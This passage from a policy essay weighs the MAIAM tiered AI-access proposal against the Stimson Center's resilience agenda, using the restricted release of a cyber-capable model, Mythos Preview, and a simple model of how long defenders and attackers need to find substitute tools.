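In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access and reject the idea that everyone should eventually get the most capable systems. Small models for learning would be open to all. Models for research and business would require more identification from users as the models become more capable. Frontier systems would go only to vetted organisations for approved purposes, and every use would be recorded. Public bodies would place each system in the highest tier called for by any one of four criteria: its capability, its autonomy, its field of use, or its purpose and safety record.

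Their main argument is that nobody can recall published weights, and that a developer's safety tests are weak evidence about the altered versions others make. This is a strong argument against publishing the weights of a dangerous model, but it doesn't show that ordinary customers shouldn't use the model on the developer's servers. Anthropic kept Fable 5's weights private and still sold access to anyone. Under MAIAM, the ability to work for long periods with little supervision also moves a system towards the top tier. That would probably include Fable, so Ruth the accountant could lose a tool she now uses without vetting.

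The tiers are permanent partly because their formula leaves out what attackers can already get and how many flaws defenders have repaired. The permitted breadth of access depends only on the model's capability, autonomy, field of use and demonstrated safety, so Mythos Preview would stay in the same tier even if somebody posted an equal model for download tomorrow. Özcan and colleagues also accept that some models may never be safe to publish, but they expect the tiers to change as safeguards improve.

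In the baseline of Commey's model, restricting an AI model delays defenders without access more than the skilled attackers it is aimed at. Those defenders need 1.43 years on average to find a substitute, while the attackers need 1.05. If the AI model is equally useful to both groups, releasing it after one year adds 0.50 units of expected capability for the excluded defenders (e^−0.70) and 0.39 for the skilled attackers (e^−0.95). But attackers with few resources, who have almost no other source of the capability, would gain nearly a full unit. Permanent access tiers are most defensible where such people could do enormous harm, as they might with biological weapons.

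Toh and Jain admit that "restricting frontier access concentrates capability in fewer hands". They would address this with a broad middle tier and access for vetted researchers and auditors. They also would not let developers decide who gets access, which answers part of the objection to Anthropic's role. But they offer refused users no appeal and set no limits on the public bodies that run the tiers. A public gatekeeper can also act without publishing its reasons, as the US government did in June 2026. If a restriction has no end date, excluded users would need stronger protection than under a temporary rule, but MAIAM gives them less.

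### Resilience instead of restriction

The Stimson Center wants governments to focus their money and attention on making systems harder to attack. It recommends faster patching, more resources where maintainers need them, and perhaps software that detects intruders by their behaviour, even when they use an unknown flaw. It also wants the US government to keep supporting open models. Making systems harder to attack is the better long-term investment because repairs also protect against models that no American company controls.

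In the first weeks after a release without cyber safeguards, attackers could use the model before software makers had finished their fixes. Software that detects intruders by their behaviour would give some protection during those weeks, but only to organisations already running it. Anthropic's framework also calls for large investments in resilience, but warns that the most important ones "take years to build and cannot be stood up in a crisis". The Stimson Center offers no separate solution for these weeks, but it seems to recognise the problem, since it concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right.

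Its claim that restriction diverts money from resilience is also hard to support with the Mythos case. Anthropic offered its early partners $100 million in usage credits to find and fix flaws, so the restriction came with money for defence. The Trump administration did propose cutting the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's 2027 budget by $700 million, but there is no evidence that limits on Mythos caused this. It is more plausible that restriction diverts political attention, since officials who spent June arguing over export controls had less time for rural hospitals and water companies.

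A reviewer could make a developer pay for some of the resilience that the Stimson Center wants. Under the one-page rule, Anthropic would have had to show in August and November that defenders were using the delay. Paying for open-source repairs would have been the most convincing way to show this.
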